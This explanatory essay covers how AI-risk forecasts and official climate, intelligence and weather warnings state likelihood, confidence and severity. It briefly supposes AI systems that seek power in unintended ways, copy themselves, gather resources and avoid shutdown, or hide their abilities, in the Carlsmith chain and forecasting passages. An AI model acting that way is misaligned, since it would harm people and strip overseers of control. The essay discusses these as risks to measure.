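| Ability | Does the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Beats a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks |
| Cost | No limit given | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Rule for settling it | Passes a broad set of tests, and teams with full access find no weak point after months of searching | More than half of the panel agrees that it exists |

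An AI system could meet Legg's definition but fail the panel's because it was worse than good tax lawyers or cost ten times as much. Even a system that met every condition would not qualify under the panel's definition until more than half of the panel accepted that it had met them.

The 2050 date also comes with a condition that headlines can easily drop. Experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree at some point before 2100, and then gave the year they expected if it did. Half of 80% is 40%, so the survey suggests about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The date by which it is as likely as not would be in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as one person's answers, so it's only approximate.)

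Legg and the typical expert disagree about the speed of progress, though by less than "2028" and "2050" suggest, because their definitions of AGI also differ. In the interview, Legg expected "Full AGI" three to six years after the minimal kind. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. If the minimal kind arrives around 2028, Legg would expect the full kind by about 2034. The panel's definition demands less ability than full AGI, yet its answers imply only about a 20% chance of meeting that definition by 2039.

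The period a question covers can also hide agreement between forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who had opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants also forecast a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including cases where AI caused the population to fall by at least half and human wellbeing to drop sharply. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics did see a danger from AI, but they mostly thought it was further away or would take a different form from the one in the original question.

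### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may still be able to estimate the chance of each step that would have to happen first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% |
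| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying these gives 13.5%. The remaining steps, which lead from great damage to a permanent loss of human power, lower the estimate to about 5%. Later steps describe larger, less likely events, so anyone who quotes a number has to say which step it belongs to. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% next to forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, and notes that the definitions differ. The difference matters because a trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash in which nobody dies.

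The chain helps people find where they disagree. If Carlsmith says 5% and a critic says 0.5%, they can compare their numbers step by step until they find a large difference, and then argue about that step.

Critics worry that multiplying the probabilities of several steps produces a small number almost regardless of the subject. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but six steps at 60% each give less than 5%. People who are unsure about a step tend to choose a middling probability, and a few such cautious choices can make a likely event look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people often forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which should make many of the later ones more likely. A sceptic can make the opposite complaint, that forecasters who don't know how likely something is may say 40% when they should say 1%.

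A chain also covers only one route. Carlsmith's is about AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Adding up estimates for several routes can give too high a total, because naming particular causes tends to raise people's answers, as it did in YouGov's polls. Karger and colleagues propose training forecasters to notice when their estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole.

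To choose which steps to ask about, Karger and colleagues also look for those whose outcome would change people's forecasts. Suppose forecasters would put the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average if AI became strong at software engineering by 2030, and at 2% if it didn't. Karger and colleagues score the step by dividing that ten-point difference by how much the forecasters disagree within each case. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, since the answer wouldn't change anyone's forecast about AI.

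### What forecasters got wrong about AI

By the time of the institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

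Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths questions, and models had reached 94% by September.

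Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. An older analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated measures such as computing power. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. It is therefore fair to say that forecasters underestimate AI's performance on tests of ability, but less reliable to say that they underestimate its effects on the world.

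Anyone who gave extinction a low probability because powerful AI seemed a century away should raise their estimate now, and that probably includes some of the superforecasters. But timing is only part of the estimate. If we raise the probability of Carlsmith's first step from 65% to 100% and leave the other steps unchanged, the final figure rises from 5% to just under 8%. Faster progress might also raise the probabilities of the later steps by leaving less time for safety research, but we can't work out from benchmark scores how large that increase would be.

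The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including extinction. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall. So the record gives little reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group gave it 88%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates of the risk closer together. One was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Karger said even the best of these questions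 could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups.

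## How do climate and intelligence reports express likelihood and confidence?

A forecast of a 3% chance of extinction from AI gives a likelihood but no level of confidence. Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts have official terms for both. Like people who warn about AI, they write for governments, often about events with no close precedent.

Authors for the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, follow rules set out in the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Analysts at the US intelligence agencies follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies.

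| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

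US intelligence analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A reader who sees "unlikely" therefore knows only that the chance is below about a third.

### How the IPCC rates a finding

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement among researchers as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for this step, so two teams could assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also stress that confidence isn't a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean, say, an 80% chance of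 being right.

Authors can add a likelihood if observations, models or expert judgement support one. Their confidence should then normally be high or very high, and if it is, they don't have to state it. A "very unlikely" with no stated confidence level in an IPCC report therefore implies high or very high confidence, but a reader has to know the rules to realise this. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give only those two ratings, with no confidence level or probability. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

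Magnitude is part of the finding and has no scale of its own. Authors should state it only as precisely as the evidence allows. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they can give a confidence level for the direction alone. They can attach a likelihood to a range of values when the evidence supports one. An economist following these rules might express high confidence that AI will reduce demand for translators, without saying whether the drop will be 10% or 90%.

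One real finding concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, quote it, and it breaks down like this:

| Part of the claim | What the IPCC wrote |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An "abrupt transition or collapse" of the circulation |
| Period | The twenty-first century |
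| Condition | "The scenarios considered" |
| Likelihood | "Very unlikely" (0–10%) |
| Confidence | "High confidence" |

Only the words "abrupt transition or collapse" describe the size of the event. The sentence doesn't indicate how many harvests would fail or how many homes would flood, which a government would need to know before comparing this danger with others. A smaller change, such as a slight weakening of the currents, would need a separate finding with its own likelihood. "High confidence" applies to the whole statement that a collapse is very unlikely. Someone who skims the sentence and remembers "collapse" and "high confidence" will take it to mean nearly the opposite.

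Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned authors that readers may adjust their interpretation of likelihood terms to fit how serious the consequences seem, citing Patt and Schrag's experiment with the Boston hurricane. They offered no specific remedy, though some of their other advice would help. They prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, to a word when there is enough information. They also suggest giving both sides of a probability, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, which should offset the tendency of "unlikely" to direct attention to the outcome not happening.

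The IPCC has started work on its seventh assessment, and in February 2026 the 2010 rules were still the reference. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for IPCC workshops that the IPCC has not endorsed, cited them when explaining how authors qualify their findings. It also suggested borrowing from GRADE, a framework that rates a body of evidence on points such as bias and inconsistency. That would make confidence ratings easier to check without replacing the two scales.

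### What do authors and readers make of the terms?

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, examined three IPCC special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice, and found that authors' use of confidence terms continued to rise, as it had in earlier reports. Janzwood also interviewed authors. According to Kause and colleagues' summary, some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. "High confidence" could therefore mean different things in two chapters, and a reader would have no way to tell.

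In 2018 Kause and colleagues surveyed experts who were working on IPCC reports. Of the 346 who opened the survey, about 210 to 250 answered each question on how to turn evidence and agreement into a confidence level. The experts also gave the range of probabilities they thought each likelihood phrase represented, both alone and in sentences from real reports. These are the shares of their ranges that fell inside the official range.

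| | With "high confidence" | With "medium confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" (66–100%) | 50% | 18% |
| "Very unlikely" (0–10%) | 42% | 20% |

The test was strict. An expert who took "likely" to mean 60–80% would have failed it, even though Mastrandrea and colleagues had described the boundaries as fuzzy. The difference between the columns is more informative, because "likely" has the same official range at every confidence level, yet the experts gave wider ranges for medium confidence, with both ends closer to 50%.

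That means less confidence makes an improbable disaster sound more likely. If the people who write such reports interpret them this way, a politician who reads that extinction from AI is "very unlikely (medium confidence)" may well do so too. Adjusting the number can be reasonable if the author ignored the weakness of the evidence. But the engineer's 10% for the new machine already allowed for doubt about the evidence, so a reader who raised it would count that doubt twice.

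Familiarity with the rules varied by field. Among physical scientists, of whom only 16 answered, 81% said they followed the rules on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. One expert asked how likely it was that mainstream economics "is right about things". It is similarly hard to assign a likelihood to claims about AI and jobs, because they depend on which economic theory is right as well as on data.

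Members of the public also depart from the official ranges. Kause and colleagues cite research by Budescu and colleagues (2014), who asked people in different countries to translate the IPCC's terms into numbers. Readers tended to choose numbers too close to the middle of the scale, interpreting "very unlikely" as likelier than the IPCC intended and "very likely" as less likely. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", reduced this tendency and made readers' interpretations more consistent. This adds only a few characters and is probably the most useful practice from this research to copy in a warning about AI.

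### Two sentences instead of one

Analysts who follow Directive 203 must use its likelihood terms and explain what makes them uncertain. They can base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the amount and quality of source material, and on their own understanding of the topic. ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, but it forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may write "An invasion is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement", but not "We have moderate confidence that an invasion is likely."

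A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), which covers events up to April 2019, traces this rule to senior officials' confusion over assessments that gave likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to separate the two in the President's Daily Brief and some other reports, and in 2015 ODNI extended the rule to all the agencies. The confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new instructions in late 2018. They disagreed about what should count towards confidence, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper relies on internal documents and officials' comments, so it can't show how many readers misunderstood or whether separate sentences helped any of them.

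Its authors also think that the two scales overlap, because the same evidence affects both. They give the example of an analyst who writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then expresses low confidence in the judgement, which they call nonsensical. A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose the analyst puts the invasion at 97% but thinks that new evidence might lower the estimate to 50%. The chance of finding such evidence can be at most 6%, because

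6% × 50% + 94% × 100% = 97%.

An analyst who is almost certain of a claim should expect that their estimate probably won't move far. If an analyst at 97% saw more than a small chance that new evidence would lower the estimate a lot, it should already be below 97%. An analyst with fragmentary evidence can rarely expect an estimate to be that stable.

The same limit applies to very low probabilities, but it is less reassuring for extinction. An estimate of 1% could have a one in ten chance of rising to 10% and a nine in ten chance of falling to zero. That rise is only nine percentage points, but it would increase expected deaths from 80 million to 800 million. An AI expert could therefore sensibly call extinction very unlikely and have low confidence in that estimate.

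### Confidence in place of likelihood

*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) shows how easily a report can use confidence in place of likelihood. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, a formal assessment on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, explained the difference between the two in its opening pages. Its main findings then used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgement. When the estimate said "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, readers couldn't tell whether the chance of a restart was closer to 20% or 60%.

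The analysts mostly wrote "confidence" about the past and "probably" about the future, perhaps because it felt strange to assign a probability to something that had already happened. AI researchers could make the same mistake when they discuss whether a current model is hiding its abilities, since that question already has an answer, even though nobody knows it.

The estimate also called it "unlikely" that Iran would be able to make enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this wording could mean a 10% or 40% chance, held with high or low confidence, and that the four combinations might call for different policies. They would have written something like "There is roughly a 10 percent chance", then given the confidence level and the reason for it. A president might wait for more intelligence if confidence were low, but would gain little by waiting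 if it were high.

Their model sentences combine likelihood and confidence, which ODNI banned three years later. But "a 10 percent chance, though we have low confidence in this estimate" is hard to misread, because "in this estimate" makes clear what the confidence refers to. The muddled sentences were unclear because they left that out. Splitting likelihood and confidence into two sentences helps by forcing the analyst to write something like "in this judgement", but it also makes it easier for a journalist to quote the likelihood without the confidence.

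In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding two ratings to some of its reports, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014). Percentages gave the probability that a judgement was right, and the letters A, B and C gave confidence in the sources. The agency tried this partly because officials wondered why analysts couldn't use percentages as weather forecasters did. It surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few were enthusiastic about the letters, so the agency kept the percentages for a few years and dropped the letters. With so few replies this is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers may welcome a probability and still have little use for a rating of what it is based on.

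### Likelihood and consequence

Friedman and Zeckhauser's main argument is about a third quantity, consequences. They think analysts should identify the likelihood and consequences of each possible outcome separately before considering them together. An analyst who leaves out likelihood encourages probability neglect. An analyst who reports only what will probably happen makes the opposite mistake, which they call consequence neglect, and may never mention an improbable disaster.

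Their example of missing likelihood is the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which stated, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", without indicating how probable this was. Officials already knew how bad an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be, but they needed to know how likely it was. Without that, they could read the estimate to suit their existing views. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement also gives no likelihood, although its signatories were setting a priority, while the Iraq analysts were supposed to be judging a fact.

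Consequence neglect can come from how people judge analysts. In 2012 an analyst might have given Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60% chance of staying in power through the year. If her score is the share of her predictions that come true, she should say "he will stay" and expect 0.6 points. If she reports both chances and gets 0.6 points when he stays and 0.4 when he goes, she can expect only

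0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Under this kind of scoring, an analyst who wants a good record will leave out the less likely outcome, even one as important as extinction, if its probability is only 10%. The Brier score doesn't have this problem.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also reviewed 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Just over half examined a single possibility without explaining any alternatives, and only 16 gave numerical probabilities. A 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union was the only one to give them for more than two outcomes. It described four scenarios for the coming year in a few lines each and gave each a rough probability. Readers could see which scenario was most likely and which would be worst, and decide which deserved the most preparation.

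Analysts who focus on confidence can also overlook consequences. The US Army's manual told intelligence officers to grade each report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for how probable the content was. Neither grade measured how much the report would matter if it were true. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The Navy traced it to the Peruvian ambassador's chef and discarded it. Friedman and Zeckhauser think nobody should have issued a warning based on the chef alone, but that the possible consequences were a reason to keep the report and look for others like it.

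Friedman and Zeckhauser combine the two quantities by multiplying them, an approach Kaplan and Garrick opposed. The disagreement matters less if the analyst has stated both numbers, since readers can then weigh them as they like.

Some official language mixes likelihood with severity. Marchio reproduces a text box that the National Intelligence Council began printing in its estimates around 2005. The box explained that "we cannot rule out" meant an unlikely or remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. Readers who had studied the box would understand that the chance was small, but others might think the danger was real and growing.

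### Applying the scales to AI

Anyone can use the likelihood scales to look up the word for a numerical estimate about AI, but the results are strange. The table uses 15% for Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" and 97% for Eliezer Yudkowsky's "above 95%".

| Chance of extinction from AI | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | Exceptionally unlikely | None, since the scale starts at 1% |
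| 3% (AI experts, by 2100) | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% (Hubinger, within a decade) | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 97% (Yudkowsky) | Very likely | Almost certain |

The typical AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a 3% chance, which an analyst following Directive 203 would have to call "almost no chance." That 3% amounts to an expected 240 million deaths, so the term would be a poor guide to how much effort the danger deserves. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point about the risk of terrorists capturing a Pakistani nuclear weapon. A "remote" chance could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and a government should respond very differently to each. Reports on dangers this large therefore need to give the probability as a number, and adding a verbal term helps little.

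The confidence scales fit less well, because the evidence about extinction from AI is thinner than most climate evidence and experts disagree more. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament still differed by a factor of about eight after months of discussion. Under the IPCC's rules, authors would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. Under Directive 203, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement just because it may be wrong, so they would give a likelihood and explain how weak its basis was.

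The American approach seems better for this question, since officials who are given no number still have to act on their own estimate. But the IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement are worth keeping, because "low confidence" alone could mean either that nobody has good data or that experts interpret the same data differently. For this reason, one expert in Kause and colleagues' survey refused to use confidence levels and reported only the two ratings.

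Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to judge a cause and its effect separately when one depends on the other. Experts might have robust evidence that companies are trying to build superintelligence but only limited evidence about whether people could control it. A single rating for "AI will cause extinction" would hide that difference. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. This should help where colleagues have discussed the dangers of AI for years and may have adopted one another's estimates.

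These rules still let experts express high confidence that something is merely possible. IPCC authors usually give either a likelihood or a confidence level, so a finding can have a confidence level but no likelihood. A panel on AI could write "AI could cause human extinction (high confidence)", and both Yudkowsky and someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could sign it. Many readers would see "extinction" next to "high confidence" and take the sentence for a prediction. The National Intelligence Council's text box partly avoided this problem by reserving "might" for cases in which analysts had too little information to judge the likelihood. By that definition, an analyst who writes that AI might cause extinction has no estimate of how likely that is, even if the rest of the sentence sounds confident.

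## Do two-part warnings and risk matrices keep severity and likelihood apart?

Weather services have to tell the public how likely a storm is and how much damage it could do. Since 2011 the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, has based its warnings on a risk matrix that combines the likelihood of damage with its severity. Each cell has a colour, which is usually all the public sees.

Red always means that severe damage is likely. Amber can mean that moderate damage is likely, or that severe damage is possible but unlikely. Yellow covers even more combinations, from a likely nuisance to a remote chance of something severe. The colours work roughly like expected loss, since a rare large harm can get the same rating as a common small one. But people may need to respond differently to the two kinds of amber, and they can't distinguish them by colour alone. If moderate damage is likely,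 a driver should probably cancel any trip that can wait. If severe damage is possible but unlikely, it may be enough to keep checking the forecast and be ready to stay indoors.

### Amber with an explanation

Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, tested whether adding information to warnings helps. They showed wind warnings to 550 people, half in London and half in Yorkshire and the Humber. One group saw only colours. Another also read a sentence giving the likelihood and severity of the damage, and a third saw the colours, the sentence and the grid with the right cell ticked. Participants rated each warning on scales from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the two groups that got an explanation.

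| Warning | Likelihood (sentence) | Likelihood (with grid) | Severity (sentence) | Severity (with grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber: moderate damage likely | 60 | 65 | 56 | 63 |
| Amber: severe damage unlikely | 51 | 53 | 52 | 60 |
| Red: severe damage likely | 76 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Participants paid attention to likelihood. In both groups, unlikely severe damage concerned them less than likely moderate damage, the opposite of what probability neglect would predict. But most had presumably lived through strong winds, so they might react differently to an unfamiliar danger such as extinction.

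People didn't keep likelihood and severity apart. The red warning gave the same likelihood as the amber warning about moderate damage, yet people rated the red one 16 points likelier with the sentence and 10 points likelier with the grid. That looks like the severity effect, although the colour also changed, and red itself may be alarming. Likelihood also affected ratings of severity. People rated the amber warning about severe damage as less severe than the one about moderate damage. They were asked how severe they expected the impact to be, so some may have allowed for the chance that nothing would happen. Asking how bad the damage would be if it occurred might have produced a different answer.

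Average concern about an amber warning was 54 among people who saw only the colour. It fell to 46 when people were told in a sentence that severe damage was unlikely, but with the grid it was back at 54. For red warnings, the format made no clear difference on any measure.

Explaining the likelihood didn't increase trust either. Trust in the forecast averaged 61 when severe damage was unlikely and over 70 for red warnings. Taylor and colleagues suspect that people used "trust" to mean confidence that the storm would come. If so, people treated a low likelihood as a sign of a weak forecast, even though a forecaster can have strong evidence that a storm is unlikely.

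People who read that severe damage was unlikely were also the least willing to take precautions, which is reasonable if the precautions are burdensome. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these warnings should recommend something easy, such as checking for updates.

Readers can also misunderstand the words on the axes. Taylor, Summers and Jenkins (2025), in *Describing likelihood and impact in impact-based forecasts*, asked over 1,500 people in England to place these words on scales from 0 to 100. People placed words such as "medium" near the middle. "Very low" and "low" impact had almost the same average, 33 and 34, while "catastrophic" impact averaged below 75. Among the words for likelihood, only "high" scored above 60. Even "observed", which can mean that the damage is already happening, scored near 50. So readers may take a warning of "catastrophic" damage to mean only serious damage,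 which would leave the scale with no stronger word for extinction.

### Percentages, colours and labels

*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 489 students decided whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, with seven forecasts for each. Some students saw the likelihood of a tornado as a green, yellow or orange bar, and others saw it as a percentage. They all knew that any tornado would have wind speeds in the same narrow range, so only the likelihood changed.

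When the true chance was between 25% and 40%, students who saw colours overestimated it by 42 points on average, and those who saw percentages by 18. The colour group's severity ratings also varied the most, although the actual severity never changed. Adding a range of percentages to the colour helped, but students did better with the range alone. Percentages reduced the confusion between severity and likelihood but didn't eliminate it, because students who saw them still changed their severity ratings from one forecast to the next.

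The colours in a risk matrix can also distort choices. According to a leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which studied risk communication, people deciding which risk to reduce were drawn to changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. People who were good with numbers did this the most. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

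Most grids also have steps that are larger than they look. The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of serious dangers to the country, scores likelihood from 1 to 5, but each step up means a danger is about five times as likely. A reader who goes by the scores will think a 4 is only slightly more likely than a 3.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tried to make those steps clearer in two experiments with the British public. In the first, 1,426 people answered 18 questions that involved comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more. They averaged 7.2 correct answers with a written description, 7.6 with a standard grid and 7.8 with a grid whose cells grew towards the worst corner. Only the grid with growing cells was clearly better than the written description, and the difference was small.

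In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, some saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The larger labels raised the average from 7.6 correct answers to 10.4. They let people read the answers to some questions directly off the labels, but most of the improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. One written description with the larger labels did about as well as the grids, so the labels mattered more than the picture. The larger labels made it slightly harder to answer simple questions, such as the likelihood of a single risk.

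No design changed which part of a risk people preferred to reduce. Participants could lower either the likelihood or the impact of a flood by one step, at the same cost. In the first experiment they slightly preferred to lower the impact, choosing it about 55% of the time.

### When a grid ranks risks backwards

Many organisations multiply a risk's impact and likelihood scores to get a single rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) objects that the scores only put risks in order, so multiplying them has no real meaning. Suppose one risk scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and another scores 3 for both. Multiplying gives 5 and 9, which makes the second look nearly twice as bad. But if each step on both scales is a fivefold increase, the products should be 625 × 1 and 25 × 25, which are equal.

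A grid can misrank risks even if nobody multiplies anything. Krisper retells an example about two fuel leaks, one of which spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other 10 pounds once a week. On a US military grid, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, so the 10-pound leak would rank as the greater risk because each spill is larger, even though it loses less fuel in total.

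The example comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox, who showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. They can also be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are less frequent, as they often are. In the invented grid below, a chance under 50% is low and fewer than 500 deaths is minor.

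| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Colour on the grid | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 300 | Green (low chance, minor) | 135 |
| B | 15% | 600 | Amber (low chance, severe) | 90 |

The grid ranks B above A, although A has the larger expected loss. If all the other risks follow the same pattern, with the chance falling by ten percentage points for every 100 extra deaths, every amber risk has a smaller expected loss than every green one. Someone who used the colours to judge whether a green risk or an amber one had the larger expected loss would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

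Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The deadlier infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix's colours still ranked the real infections correctly. The lowest category, however, included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The ranking failed only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four hypothetical infections based on the trend in the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

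Cox's objection also assumes that expected loss is the right way to rank risks. Kaplan and Garrick disagreed, and a government could reasonably rank B first to give extra weight to large disasters. If it does, it should say so, because readers can't tell from the grid whether the ranking was deliberate or just a result of where somebody drew the lines.

### One number for an asteroid

Astronomers combine severity and likelihood in a single number. The Torino scale, which dates from 1999, rates an asteroid's danger from 0 to 10, based on its chance of hitting the Earth and the energy it would release. An asteroid that could destroy a city scores 3 once the chance of impact reaches 1%, and its score stays at 3 until impact is certain, when it rises to 8.

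In December 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4 that might hit the Earth in December 2032. They estimated it was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city.

| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact | Torino score |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Just over 1% | 3 |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 3 |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 0 |

Almost all of what changed during these four weeks was the likelihood of impact, not the possible damage. The score was a poor guide to that likelihood, because it stayed at 3 while the chance roughly tripled. Scores for different asteroids are even easier to misread. In December 2004 a larger asteroid, Apophis, briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth and scored 4, because it could have devastated a whole region. Anyone who read the scores as likelihoods would wrongly conclude that Apophis had been the more likely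 of the two to hit. NASA avoided some of this confusion by also publishing the percentages.

The rise to 3.1% looked ominous, but it came from ordinary progress in measuring the orbit. Suppose the first observations show that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better observations then narrow the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If not, the chance falls to zero. Before the new observations, there is a 40% chance of the rise and a 60% chance of the fall, and

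40% × 3.2% + 60% × 0% = 1.3%.

So the estimate was more likely to fall than to rise, and a rise was no reason to expect another. A rising p(doom) might likewise mean only that researchers have ruled out some of the safe outcomes. Unlike AI researchers, though, the astronomers knew how far each observation should move their estimate and could settle the question within weeks.

### After a downgrade

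A hurricane's severity often changes between warnings. *Weather warning uncertainty* (2017) reports two experiments in which people watched a series of warnings about an approaching storm. The storm strengthened from category 1 to category 5 or weakened from 5 to 1, but its probability stayed the same. People who saw a category 5 warning at any point generally overestimated the threat, even if later warnings had downgraded the storm. The size of this effect depended on what they had to judge.

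The forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam had a similar tendency. One possible reason is asymmetric loss. In *Is Anchoring on Forecasts of Severe Weather an Adaptive Heuristic?*, Losee considers whether people who stick to the severe forecast are choosing the safer mistake.

The probability of the hurricane stayed the same throughout the experiments, so they don't show what happens when someone lowers a probability, as NASA did for 2024 YR4.

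### Putting AI on the National Risk Register

A chart of AI risks could borrow some features from these displays. Percentages helped people judge likelihood, and the labels from 1 to 625 helped them compare risks. Colour is better for alarming people quickly than for explaining a risk, since red warnings caused plenty of concern without any explanation. None of the displays got people to judge severity entirely separately from likelihood.

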